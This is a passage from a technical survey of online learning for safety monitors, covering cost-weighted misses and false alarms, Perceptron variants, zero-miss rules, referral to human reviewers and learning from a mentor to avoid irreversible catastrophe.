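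| | Quiet day | Bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty +1 |
| Strict | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

If at most half the days are bad, the best plan in hindsight is to be lenient every day, which earns an average of 1. If every day is bad, the operator can be lenient only half the time and earns 0.

Nature can exploit the difference as follows.

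1. It sends bad days until the operator's overall share of lenient days has fallen to three quarters.
2. It then sends equally many quiet days, and starts again.

The operator cannot stay lenient until the bad days end, because if they never ended, she would have to reduce her share of lenient days to half. Before reaching half, her share must fall to three quarters, and by then she has been strict on at least a quarter of the days so far. After the quiet days that follow, half of all days have been quiet, so being lenient throughout would have earned an average of 1 per day and respected the limit. But the days before the quiet spell make up at least half of the total, so she has been strict on at least an eighth of all days and has earned an average of at most 7/8. This shortfall of at least 1/8 recurs in every cycle.

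She had to be careful because the bad days might have continued, but a comparison made in hindsight doesn't account for that. Mannor and colleagues show that the convex hull is an attainable benchmark. In this game, it is the straight line between the two extremes, which equals 1 minus the share of bad days. When half the days are bad, the guarantee drops from 1 to ½.

#### A relaxed goal

In *Online Classification with Specificity Constraints*, Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin (2010) apply this to classifiers. Each of m classifiers gives a probability that the case is positive, and the algorithm chooses one of them at random in each round. It must keep its false-positive rate (the share of negative cases it calls positive) at or below a cap γ in the long run. The goal is for its true-positive rate (the share of positive cases it catches) to match that of the best mixture of classifiers in hindsight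 that respects the cap. They show that this is a special case of the problem with average limits, so the goal cannot be achieved in general. The methods for attaining the convex hull may also take too much computation to be practical.

Their relaxed goal is the best true-positive rate that any of the classifiers achieves without the cap, minus a constant α. In general, the smallest α they can use is the largest possible gap between the best rate without the cap and the best rate with it.

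The algorithm, Constrained Regret Matching, keeps a tally for each classifier of how far its true-positive rate exceeds the algorithm's own rate plus α. Another tally tracks how far the algorithm's false-positive rate exceeds γ. In each round, the algorithm chooses probabilities for the classifiers so that no possible next case can, on average, increase the positive tallies. If α is large enough, such probabilities always exist, and the algorithm can find them by solving a linear program. The excesses shrink to zero at a rate of one over the square root of the number of rounds. Some classifier must always keep its chance of a false positive below γ, since otherwise no algorithm could guarantee keeping its own false-positive rate within γ.

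With two classifiers the method is simple. Suppose that the first has a false-positive rate of up to γ₁, above the cap, and the second of at most γ₂, below it. The second also catches at least a share λ of positive cases. The algorithm never uses the first with a probability above (γ − γ₂)/(γ₁ − γ₂), and

α = (1 − λ)(γ₁ − γ)/(γ₁ − γ₂).

Bernstein and colleagues' experiment uses γ = 0.3, γ₁ = 0.4, γ₂ = 0.2 and λ = 0.7. The first classifier then gets a probability of at most one half, and α = 0.15. An even mixture of the two classifiers misses this fraction of positive cases if the first catches all of them and the second catches only 70%.

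A simulation compared the algorithm with an ordinary regret minimiser that puts a fixed weight w on false positives. The cases came in episodes of growing length, and in every other episode the first classifier caught all the positive cases but broke the cap. At w = 1.1, the regret minimiser caught more positive cases than the algorithm but exceeded the cap most of the time. At w = 1.4, it stayed within the cap but always caught fewer. At w = 1.3 and 1.33, it came close to staying within the cap and usually caught fewer. This was a single simulation designed to make the cap matter, but it illustrates why a fixed weight is a poor substitute for a cap when conditions change.

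#### Capping the miss rate instead

We can cap misses by swapping the labels so that "positive" means safe. The false-positive rate is then the share of violations that the monitor passes, which is its miss rate, and the true-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it passes. By the theorem, the monitor's miss rate will in the long run be at most γ, and the share of safe cases it passes will be at most α below the best candidate's.

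It is now easy to meet the condition that some classifier always respects the cap, because a rule that flags everything never misses a violation. But if that is the only strict rule available, the guarantee is weak. Suppose the cap is 1%, a lenient rule misses up to 5% of violations and passes 99% of safe cases, and the strict rule flags everything. Then λ = 0 and γ₂ = 0, so α = 0.8. The monitor can use the lenient rule only a fifth of the time, and the theorem guarantees only that it will pass 19% of safe cases.

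With a better strict rule, one that misses at most 0.5% of violations and passes at least 70% of safe cases, α falls to 0.27 and the promise rises to about 72%. Almost all of that comes from the strict rule itself, so under a tight cap a designer gains more by improving the strictest rule than by improving how the monitor mixes rules.

A cap on the miss rate also doesn't limit the total number of misses. With 10,000 violations, a 1% cap allows 100 misses, and they could all come in the same week.

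### Competing only with rules that never miss

Another way to keep a learner from accepting misses in exchange for fewer false alarms is to compare the monitor only with candidates that never miss. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour develop this approach in *Reliable Agnostic Learning* for a learner that trains on random cases from a fixed distribution. ("Agnostic" means that no candidate has to be always right.) Their main example is a spam filter that must not block legitimate mail, which would be a false alarm, but they note that the definitions work equally well for misses. For a monitor, the learner must produce a rule whose miss rate is at most ε and whose false-alarm rate is within ε of the lowest among the candidates that never miss.

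They reduce this to ordinary learning, where both errors count alike, by deliberately corrupting the data. In the monitor's version, the learner relabels each safe case as a violation with probability ½ − ε/4, then looks for a rule whose total error on the altered data is within ε²/2 of the best. Flagging a safe case now counts as an error with probability ½ + ε/4, and passing it counts as one with probability ½ − ε/4. Getting a safe case right therefore reduces the expected error by only ε/2, whereas a missed violation still counts as a full error. This has the same effect as a cost ratio of C = 2/ε, which is 200 for ε = 0.01.

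The rates in this definition are shares of all cases, so a low miss rate means little when violations are rare. If one case in 1,000 is a violation, a rule that passes everything has a miss rate of 0.001 and satisfies ε = 0.01. To be sure of catching 99% of these violations, a designer would need ε = 0.00001. The ordinary learner's error rate would then have to be within one in 20 billion of the best rule's, which is infeasible in practice.

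The comparison is also sensitive to labelling errors. If reviewers occasionally mark safe cases as violations at every level of risk, then every cutoff above the lowest appears to miss a violation, and the only candidate left for comparison is the one that flags everything. For such data, Kalai and colleagues offer a version that tolerates a set rate of each kind of error. It is close to the classical Neyman–Pearson problem in statistics, which is to minimise one error rate while keeping the other below a limit.

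Forbidding one type of error can make learning computationally easier, though. Kalai and colleagues give an efficient method for learning rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or …" with almost no false positives. The method assumes that inputs are uniformly random and that the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses. The version of the problem that counts both types of error equally was still open at the time.

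For a monitor that learns as it works, exponential weights can make a similar comparison. The monitor sets a rule's weight to zero as soon as the rule would have missed a violation, and multiplies it by e^(−η) for each false alarm. Suppose some candidate never misses, and the best such candidate raises F\* false alarms. Following the total weight as before gives

E[misses] + (1 − e^(−η)) × E[false alarms] ≤ ln N + ηF\*.

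This limits misses and false alarms separately. With 1,024 rules and F\* = 10,000, setting η = 0.001 guarantees at most 17 expected misses and 16,940 expected false alarms. Raising η to 0.01 changes these limits to 107 and 10,747. The monitor can therefore get close to the best miss-free rule's number of false alarms only by risking more misses.

Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, find the same form of trade-off when labels arrive only for cases sent to review. Their program may decline to classify a case, which for a monitor means flagging it. Its performance is compared with that of the candidate that makes no mistakes and declines least often. When the surviving rules disagree, the program declines with a small probability p and otherwise follows a rule that gives an answer. A rule that errs often is therefore likely to be caught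 within about 1/p errors. Over T cases, the program can keep its mistakes to the order of T^μ and make only about T^(1−μ) more refusals than that candidate, for a μ the designer chooses. No method improves on both exponents at once.

The constants, however, are large. The bound on mistakes grows with the number of rules rather than its logarithm. For 1,024 rules at 99% confidence, it exceeds 225,000 mistakes whatever p is. Gangrade and colleagues also give a method for adversarial cases. Its bounds depend only on the logarithm of the number of rules, but they grow faster with T.

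Both results compare the monitor only with rules that make no forbidden errors. A full theory would allow the best rule some misses and some false alarms, and bound how many more of each the monitor makes. Balcan and colleagues list this as an open problem in their 2026 paper on verifiers.

Several recent papers study closely related problems. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) uses a weighted vote with a tilted threshold for settings where no classifier is perfect, but bounds only the total number of mistakes. Two papers on programs that may abstain, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) and *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026), bound needless abstentions separately from mistakes when an adversary inserts its own cases into a random stream. The proof in the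 former assumes the label is right whenever the surviving rules agree, so it covers inserted cases but not wrong labels.

*Online Set Learning from Precision and Recall Feedback* (2026) suggests caution in applying regret bounds to other measures. In each round, its learner chooses a set of items and gets feedback on precision (the share of chosen items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that were chosen). For some very simple classes, any algorithm that always picks one of its candidate sets, including the usual form of exponential weights, has regret proportional to T. In the construction behind this result, choosing everything or nothing would do better than the best candidate.

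## Fast learners for linear monitors with unequal costs

Few organisations could run the algorithms with the best guarantees so far. The optimal monitors search trees of future cases for every disputed case, and even the threshold vote has to count the surviving rules. With only 30 yes-or-no features, there are more than 2⁴³⁵ different linear rules.

A *linear rule* gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features of a case to get a score, and flags the case if the score is high enough. A linear monitor stores one such rule instead of a set of candidates and adjusts its weights as labels arrive. The work per case grows only in proportion to the number of features. Winnow adjusts the weights by multiplying them, whereas the methods below use addition and subtraction.

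### The Perceptron

A linear monitor gives each case a score w·x, where x is the list of the case's feature values and w is the list of weights. The score is the sum of each feature value times its weight. One feature is usually the constant 1, and its weight sets how high the sum of the other terms must be before the monitor flags the case. Rosenblatt's *Perceptron*, from 1958, is the simplest of the fast learners for linear monitors.

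1. Start with every weight at zero.
2. Flag the case if w·x ≥ 0.
3. After a miss, replace w with w + x.
4. After a false alarm, replace w with w − x.
5. After a correct prediction, change nothing.

Linear rules include cutoffs on a continuous scale, which have no mistake bound, so a bound requires some gap between violations and safe cases. We assume that every case x has length ‖x‖ at most 1, and that some list of weights u, also of length 1, gives every violation a score of at least γ and every safe case a score of at most −γ. We call γ the *margin*.

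Each error then raises w·u by at least γ, since the monitor adds a violation or subtracts a safe case. Meanwhile ‖w‖² rises by at most 1 per error, because the monitor only adds a case that scored below zero and only subtracts one that scored zero or more. After M errors,

γM ≤ w·u ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √M, and so M ≤ 1/γ².

With a margin of 0.1, the Perceptron makes at most 100 errors, however many features or cases there are. As with the majority vote, the proof does not rule out that all 100 are misses.

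Speed still matters when there are very many features. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *A Framework of Sparse Online Learning and Its Applications*, give the example of spam filters with vocabularies of 10,000 to 50,000 words, or even a million. Their method adds up the corrections as usual but pulls each total towards zero before using it as a weight, so features with little evidence get a weight of exactly zero. They also extend the method to unequal costs.

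### Two places to put the cost of a miss

The cost ratio C can enter the update in two ways. The monitor can take a larger step after a miss, adding C·x instead of x. Or it can require a wider margin on violations, which must score at least C, while safe cases need only score −1 or less. It then adds or subtracts x whenever a case doesn't meet its threshold, even if the prediction was right.

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Online Classification* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) expresses the two as different versions of the *hinge loss*, a penalty that grows steadily as a score falls below its target.

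| | Penalty on a violation | Penalty on a safe case |
|---|---|---|
| Larger step | C × max(0, 1 − w·x) | max(0, 1 + w·x) |
| Wider margin | max(0, C − w·x) | max(0, 1 + w·x) |

The corresponding update moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the penalty. The wider margin makes corrections on violations more frequent, and the larger step makes each correction bigger.

In *Online Learning*, Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues (2018) trace the wider margin to the *Perceptron with uneven margins* (Li and colleagues, 2002). They also describe a cost-sensitive form of the *passive-aggressive* method from Crammer and colleagues (2006). A passive-aggressive monitor makes the smallest change to its weights that brings the current case up to the required margin. The cost-sensitive form used below changes nothing after a correct prediction and requires a margin of √C after a miss.

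#### One miss and one false alarm

Suppose a bank's monitor uses four features: the constant 1, whether the payee is new, whether the payment was made at night, and whether it bought gift cards. The current weights are −2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and C is 9.

A daytime payment for gift cards goes to a new payee. Its score is −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so the monitor lets it pass, and it turns out to be fraud. The plain Perceptron adds 1 to each of the three weights, which become −1, 2 and 1, so the same payment would now score 2. With the larger step, the monitor instead adds 9 to each original weight, which gives 7, 10 and 9 and a score of 26.

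The next payment is a legitimate one, made in the daytime to a new payee, with no gift cards. The original weights would have scored it −1, but the plain Perceptron now scores it −1 + 2 = 1 and raises a false alarm. It then subtracts 1 from each of the two weights involved. The payment would now score −1 again, and the fraud would score 0, which is just enough to flag it.

With the larger step, the honest payment scores 17, and each false alarm lowers that by only 2, so the monitor flags nine such payments before it lets one pass. By then the false alarms have returned the weights for the constant and the new payee to −2 and 1 but left the gift-card weight at 9, so the gift card stands out as the feature that mattered.

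| Update | Fraud's score after the miss | Honest payment's score | False alarms before honest payments pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Perceptron | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Larger step | 26 | 17 | 9 |
| Wider margin | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Passive-aggressive | 3 | 1.67 | 1 |

The last column assumes that no more fraud arrives in the meantime. The wider margin initially gives the same result as the plain Perceptron, but the score of 2 is well below the required 9. Three more frauds of the same kind would therefore raise the score to 5, 8 and 11, even though the monitor would have flagged all three. The extra caution builds up only as violations arrive, which is a drawback when they are rare.

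### What the larger step guarantees

The Perceptron's proof also works for the larger step, and it no longer has to assume that a perfect rule exists. We compare the version that updates only after errors with any fixed weight vector u of length U. Let L be u's total penalty over the run under the larger-step hinge loss, and let K = M+ + C·M− be the monitor's total cost.

A miss adds C·x to the weights, which raises w·u by at least C minus the penalty of u on that case. A false alarm raises w·u by at least 1 minus the penalty. Hence w·u ≥ K − L by the end. A miss raises ‖w‖² by at most C² and a false alarm by at most 1, so ‖w‖² ≤ C²M− + M+ ≤ CK. Since w·u cannot exceed U‖w‖,

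K − L ≤ U√(CK),

and solving for K gives

M+ + C·M− ≤ L + U√(CL) + CU².

If some u separates the cases with margin γ, we can scale it up to length 1/γ so that L = 0, and the bound is C/γ². The plain Perceptron already guarantees this, since it makes at most 1/γ² errors that cost at most C each, so the larger step doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee on separable data. With γ = 0.1 and C = 9, the limit on misses stays at 100, while the limit on false alarms that follows from the same proof rises from 100 to 253. Any advantage of the larger step must come from data that no linear rule fits, or from cases that weren't chosen to defeat it.

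When the data are not separable, L can be large, and the bound permits many misses. With U = 10, C = 9 and L = 10,000, the bound allows a total cost of up to 13,900, the equivalent of 1,544 misses. L can also be much larger than the real cost of the best rule. For example, a rule that gives every case a score of 1 flags everything, so its real cost is 1 per safe case, but its hinge penalty is 2 per safe case.

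The misses can be real as well as permitted. Suppose that payments all look identical to the monitor, that every fiftieth is fraud, and that C = 100. Flagging everything is the cheapest fixed rule, at a cost of 49 per fraud. With the larger step, a miss raises the score by 100 and each false alarm lowers it by 1. The monitor flags everything for a while after a miss and catches the next two frauds. After 100 false alarms, its score is below zero again, and it misses the third. It goes on missing one fraud in three indefinitely, or about 6,667 in a million payments, although the rule that flags everything misses none. (The plain Perceptron would miss them all.)

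Zhao and colleagues prove a similar bound for methods that also update when a correct prediction falls short of its margin. They also start from the observation that every miss incurs a penalty of at least C and every false alarm a penalty of at least 1, then bound the regret in hinge loss. Their regret term grows with the square root of the number of cases. The step size in their theorem depends on how far the weights stray during the run, which nobody knows in advance.

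#### Putting the cost in the threshold

A designer can also keep the updates unchanged and use C only to decide when to flag. If the monitor estimates that a case is a violation with probability p, passing it costs Cp on average and flagging it costs 1 − p. The monitor should therefore flag whenever p is at least 1/(C + 1), which is 10% for C = 9 and about 1% for C = 100. If the bank revises its estimate of C, it can change this threshold and keep the weights.

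Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2018), in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, analyse this approach for a score trained once on random cases from a fixed distribution. The training must use a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the logistic loss, and the hinge loss doesn't qualify. Applied to priced errors and the logistic loss, their result says that a suitable threshold keeps the extra cost per case, compared with the best possible classifier, to at most

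(C + 1) × √(R/2),

where R is the score's excess logistic loss per case. The bound gets weaker in proportion to C. At C = 100, an excess loss of only 0.0001 allows an extra cost of 0.71 per case, when flagging everything costs at most 1. Small errors in a probability matter a great deal when the threshold is near 1%.

### Tests on real data

Zhao and colleagues tested their methods on four public datasets, with misses nine times as costly as false alarms. Each learner went through the data once, and they averaged the results over 20 random orders. The baselines included the Perceptron, its version with uneven margins, passive-aggressive methods with and without costs, and the earlier method COG, which takes ordinary gradient steps on the two hinge losses above. Their method, ACOG, also tracks how much evidence supports each weight and how the features vary together, and it makes bigger changes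 to weights with less evidence.

The table shows total costs, rescaled so that a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9. The last column is the cost of flagging every case, calculated from the number of safe cases in each dataset. COG and ACOG are the versions with the larger step.

| Dataset | Perceptron | Uneven margins | COG | ACOG | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 50,951 | 35,976 | 25,527 | 20,307 | about 37,200 |
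| covtype | 1,377,464 | 1,340,022 | 426,122 | 305,056 | about 298,000 |
| german | 1,945 | 2,112 | 1,035 | 875 | about 700 |
| ijcnn1 | 26,303 | 18,378 | 16,398 | 12,279 | about 45,100 |

(For ijcnn1, Zhao and colleagues list 141,691 cases, but their costs and error rates fit about 50,000, which is the number used for the last column.)

Taking costs into account helped a lot. On a9a, ACOG missed 6% of the positive cases, compared with 44% for the Perceptron, but raised false alarms on 38% of the negative cases, compared with 14%. The larger step gave a lower total cost than the wider margin on all four datasets, for both COG and ACOG.

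Zhao and colleagues don't compare the learners they tested with a monitor that flags every case. On covtype and german, none of the learners did better than that monitor would. On covtype, ACOG flagged about 94% of the safe cases and still missed 1% of the positive ones. About half of the covtype cases are positive, so at a cost ratio of 9 there is little to gain by letting any case pass. Flagging everything would do much worse if violations were rare.

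The dataset closest to that situation is breast X-ray data with 163 benign cases for each malignant one. Zhao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malignant cases caught and the share of benign cases passed. Flagging everything scores 50%. The Perceptron scored 54%, uneven margins 55%, COG 69% and ACOG 72%. Even for ACOG, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was therefore 28%.

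ACOG's extra bookkeeping is slow when there are many features, but a simplified version that ignores how features vary together had a cost of only 20,661 on a9a and ran about 17 times as fast. The experiments probably overstate how well all the methods work, for two reasons. The cases came in random order, so no adversary was reacting to the monitor. Zhao and colleagues also selected the step sizes for several methods from a range between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵, whereas a live monitor's step size has to be set before the cases arrive.

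A larger comparison suggests that the older updates still perform fairly well. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonized Gradient Descent for Class Imbalanced Data Stream Online Learning*, compared 28 methods on 72 datasets, again in random order. Their new method scales its steps so that the rare and common classes contribute equally to the weight changes. With the Perceptron as the underlying learner, its average rank was 7.5 on AUC, which measures how well the scores put positive cases above negative ones. One cost-sensitive version of gradient descent had the same average rank, and the unadjusted baseline averaged 14.6.

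But another cost-sensitive version ranked 16.3, below the baseline. Zhou and colleagues blame poor parameter settings for results of this kind, and their own method has no parameters to set for the imbalance. That is convenient, but a method that balances two classes can't take into account how much more a missed violation costs a monitor than a false alarm. Their scores don't weight errors by cost either, so the results cannot show which method would have the lowest total cost at C = 100.

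### Linear monitors that never miss

None of these updates guarantees zero misses. For linear rules with a known margin γ, the monitor can instead apply the zero-miss rule efficiently. It has to check whether any weight vector of length at most 1 fits all the labels so far with margin γ and also flags the new case with that margin. This is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

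An even simpler monitor keeps a list of the cases it knows to be safe and passes a new case only if it lies within a distance of less than 2γ from one of them. It never misses, because a violation scores at least γ and a safe case at most −γ, and two such cases must be at least 2γ apart. Each false alarm adds a safe case at least 2γ away from all the others on the list. Balls of radius γ around these cases don't overlap, and they all fit in a ball of radius 1 + γ, so in d dimensions there are at most

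(1 + 1/γ)^d

false alarms. With a margin of 0.1, that is 121 in two dimensions and nearly 26 billion in ten.

#### Exponentially many false alarms

No monitor can avoid this kind of growth. The argument below uses both the class with one hidden violation and the familiar fact that high-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions.

We draw N random vectors in d dimensions, with every coordinate equal to +1/√d or −1/√d, so that each vector has length 1. The product v·v′ of two such vectors is an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds 0.45 with probability at most e^(−0.10125d). With N = e^(0.050625d) vectors there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs whose product exceeds 0.45 is less than one half. Some choice of N vectors therefore has no such pair.

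Let each vector, with a constant 1 added as an extra feature, be a possible case. For each vector v, the linear rule with weights v and −0.725 for the constant gives v a score of 1 − 0.725 = 0.275 and every other vector a score of at most 0.45 − 0.725 = −0.275. The rule therefore flags only v among the N cases. After rescaling the cases and the weights to length 1, the margin is about 0.157 in any number of dimensions.

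So the Perceptron makes at most 1/0.157² ≈ 40 errors on these cases. But since exactly one of the N cases is a violation, an adversary can, as before, force N − 1 false alarms from any monitor that must never miss a violation.

| Dimensions | Possible cases N | Perceptron's errors, at most | Zero-miss monitor's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 25,000 | 40 | about 25,000 |
| 500 | about 98 billion | 40 | about 98 billion |
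| 1,000 | about 10²² | 40 | about 10²² |

In 1,000 dimensions, the zero-miss monitor would in practice flag every new case for as long as it ran. The Perceptron flags the first case, learns that it was safe, and then passes the cases that follow until the violation arrives, which it misses. A monitor that minimises total cost would also risk missing the violation on these cases at any plausible value of C.

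A linear monitor can still raise a huge number of false alarms if its miss budget is too small. Suppose 10,000 dimensions are divided into ten blocks of 1,000, each case uses the features of only one block, and each block contains one hidden violation. One linear rule can flag all ten violations, and the Perceptron makes at most 278 errors. As with the five independent checks, each permitted miss reveals the violation in only one block. With a budget of nine misses, the monitor can therefore still raise about 10²² false alarms, while a budget of ten limits it to at most ten errors in total.

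These cases are as spread out as the geometry allows, but real cases rarely are. The monitor that keeps a list of safe cases raises a false alarm only when a safe case is unlike all those before it. If a firm's payments fall into a few hundred tight clusters, each narrower than 2γ, the monitor raises a few hundred false alarms, regardless of how many features describe each payment.

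## Irreversible misses and referring cases to a human

If a monitor passes a command that erases a firm's only backup, catching later violations can't make up for the loss. Miss budgets and penalties both assume that the monitor keeps running after a miss and that later misses still matter. If the first miss is so damaging that later ones don't matter, the designer needs to know the probability of any miss.

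### The chance of any miss

Suppose a monitor has the same small chance q of a miss on each case, independently of the others. Over T cases, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − q)^T.

If q is 1 in 10,000, this comes to 9.5% over 1,000 cases, 63% over 10,000 and 99.3% over 50,000. To keep it below 1% over a million cases, q has to be about 1 in 100 million.

Even without independence, the chance of any miss is at most the expected number of misses, because every run that contains a miss adds at least one to the count. A monitor with 0.01 expected misses therefore has at most a 1% chance of a miss. The version of exponential weights that guaranteed at most 17 expected misses gets no useful limit this way, because 17 is greater than 1.

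The expected number of misses can also greatly overstate the risk of an irreversible loss. Suppose one monitor misses exactly one violation in every run, while another misses 100 violations in one run out of 100 and none in the rest. Both average one miss per run, so they score the same whatever weight C we give a miss. But the first monitor is certain to cause an irreversible loss, while the second has a 1% chance of causing one.

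An adversary who can foresee a deterministic monitor's verdicts is certain to cause a disaster if the monitor is allowed even one miss. That leaves only the zero-miss rule, which can raise up to |H| − 1 false alarms. The designer can't reduce that maximum without further assumptions, but can often make each false alarm less harmful.

### Referring a case

A monitor can have a third action, which is to *refer* the case to someone who knows the answer and wait. If people already review every flag before the system blocks anything, referring and flagging are the same action. A false alarm then costs only the review, and the zero-miss rule needs no change. (A correct flag costs a review too, which adds to the reviewers' workload.)

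Flagging a case and referring it to a human differ if a flag blocks the case automatically. A wrong flag then does harm, such as declining a legitimate payment, whereas a referral costs one review either way. Suppose a review costs 1, a wrongful block costs B, and the case is a violation with probability p. Flagging costs (1 − p)B on average, so referring costs less when p is below 1 − 1/B. For B = 20, the monitor should block a case by itself only if the probability of a violation is at least 95%.

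Most theory on this subject calls a referral an abstention and treats both kinds of error alike. A program that must never make either error refers every case on which the surviving rules disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so the program makes at most |H| − 1 referrals. Zhang and Chaudhuri trace this result to earlier work on programs that "know what they know".

The number of referrals can far exceed the number of false alarms under the zero-miss rule. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 cases is safe. The zero-miss monitor then raises only one false alarm. A program that must never miss a violation or block a safe case has to refer each new case, and the adversary can force 1,023 referrals by keeping the safe case until last. If wrongful blocks are tolerable, referring every uncertain case is wasteful here.

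Sayedi and colleagues showed that allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of referrals. On the 1,024 cutoffs, the best combined totals of mistakes and referrals that Zhang and Chaudhuri found are the same as those for a miss budget, so permitting one mistake removes most of the referrals. But the permitted mistake could be the irreversible one, so this reduction doesn't help.

A weaker adversary doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, the adversary inserts cases of its own into a stream of ordinary random ones, and referring an inserted case is free. If the program knows the distribution of ordinary cases, then for any β > 0 it can keep its mistakes to at most

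d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

and its expected referrals of ordinary cases to 2T/β. Here d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible combination. Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1, even on a continuous scale. Over a million cases, β = 1,000,000 then gives at most 48 mistakes and two needless referrals, which is excellent if mistakes are reparable. To guarantee no mistakes at all, β must be below 1/3, where the limit on referrals is more than six per case and therefore meaningless.

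The same paper proves that, for some classes, a program that doesn't know the distribution must either make more than some constant number of mistakes on average or refer a fixed share of the ordinary cases, however long it runs. So a program that is meant to refer cases less and less often will probably have to make some mistakes, and its safety depends on how dangerous each of them is.

### Learning from a mentor

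Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, include that danger in their model. In each round, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The program's chance of getting through all T rounds without catastrophe is the product of these probabilities for the actions it takes. The program can also ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do.

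Regret is the mentor's chance of finishing the run without an irreversible error, minus the program's. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the program asks the mentor a question to approach zero as T grows. Total regret can shrink as T grows because the program is given T in advance and acts more cautiously in a longer run. The program never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. This way of learning suits irreversible errors because a program cannot learn from a miss that ends the run, whereas the earlier monitors learnt partly from their misses.

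The program also needs a way to apply an answer to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that if the program handles case x with the mentor's action for case x′ instead of the mentor's action for x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

#### Why asking rarely isn't enough

Even with local generalization, asking rarely and avoiding catastrophe conflict in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which a program asks its mentor goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. This means the program can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

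In their construction, each case is a random number between 0 and 1, and they divide this interval into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, with the highest risk in the middle of the section. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in any other, so the program can only guess in sections where it has never asked for help.

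Suppose there are a million cases, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the program guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes the wrong action in about 450,000 cases. On average, one wrong action in 40,000 causes a catastrophe. The program's chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections must be chosen carefully. With a million sections, local generalization would make each wrong action so close to harmless that the program would have about a 78% chance of getting through even if it were wrong every time.

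The construction also requires each of the two actions to be dangerous in some cases. If blocking is always safe, a monitor can avoid catastrophe without asking a human by blocking everything, and the difficulty is again limiting the number of false alarms.

#### When the risk and the questions both fade

The two aims become compatible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough against any adversary, and a finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary only chooses a distribution for each case and cannot concentrate it too heavily on a few cases. The second condition covers policies that apply a cutoff on a continuous scale, which have no finite mistake bound against an unrestricted adversary.

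The algorithm combines exponential weights with a test of familiarity:

1. Let exponential weights propose an action, using the candidate policies as its rules.
2. Look for a stored case within distance ε on which the mentor chose the proposed action. If there is none, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store the case.
3. Otherwise take the proposed action.
4. With a small probability in every round, ask the mentor anyway and use the answer to update the weights.

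The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the familiarity test limits the danger of each one. The trade is easiest to follow in the sequel by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Suppose each case has n features and the policies have Littlestone dimension d. The program asks at random with probability T^(−1/(2n+2)), which keeps its expected mistakes to at most d × T^(1/(2n+2)). With ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most

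d × L × T^(−1/(2n+2)).

The number of mistakes grows with T, but the risk each one adds falls faster. With one feature, L = 1 and d = 10, the bound over a million cases is 316 mistakes that each add at most 0.001, for a total added risk of up to 32%. Over ten billion cases, the bound on the total is about 3%.

More features make progress extremely slow.

| Features | Random questions in a run of a million cases | Length of run at which random questions fall to 10% |
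|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% of cases | 10,000 cases |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

The algorithm also asks about unfamiliar cases. Plaut and colleagues say it isn't ready for practical use. They expect an initial set of examples to help a great deal, because the algorithm would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space of cases.

#### What counts as a similar case

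The program doesn't need the value of L, but it does need to measure distances correctly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. Their example is an X-ray on which a spot measures 3 mm or 3.1 mm. The two spots probably carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would put two very different cases close together, and a suitable measure would have to put them far apart.

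Such jumps may be normal for a monitor. If passing a violation always causes a catastrophe and passing a safe case never does, the risk of passing rises from 0 to 1 between a safe case and a violation. Local generalization then requires every violation to be at least 1/L away from every safe case. The same kind of gap allowed the linear monitor of the previous section to pass only cases close to known safe ones. With such a gap, a strict enough familiarity test rules out all misses, and exponential weights do not make the monitor any safer.

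Without the gap, the program would have to make no mistakes at all, which Plaut and colleagues show is impossible in general, even with a finite VC dimension and a restricted adversary. Their positive result is therefore most useful where a wrong decision near a familiar case is only slightly dangerous. For example, it is more useful for a robot that might move a little faster than its supervisor would than for a monitor that might let a password go to a stranger because the message resembled a harmless one.

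#### Useful work as well as survival

A program that avoids catastrophe may achieve little else. The sequel extends the guarantee to programs that earn rewards in a world that nobody can reset, where each action affects what happens next. Many earlier guarantees for such worlds compare the program's performance with the best it could do from its current situation. By that measure, a program that wrecks its vehicle in the first minute has no regret, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference.

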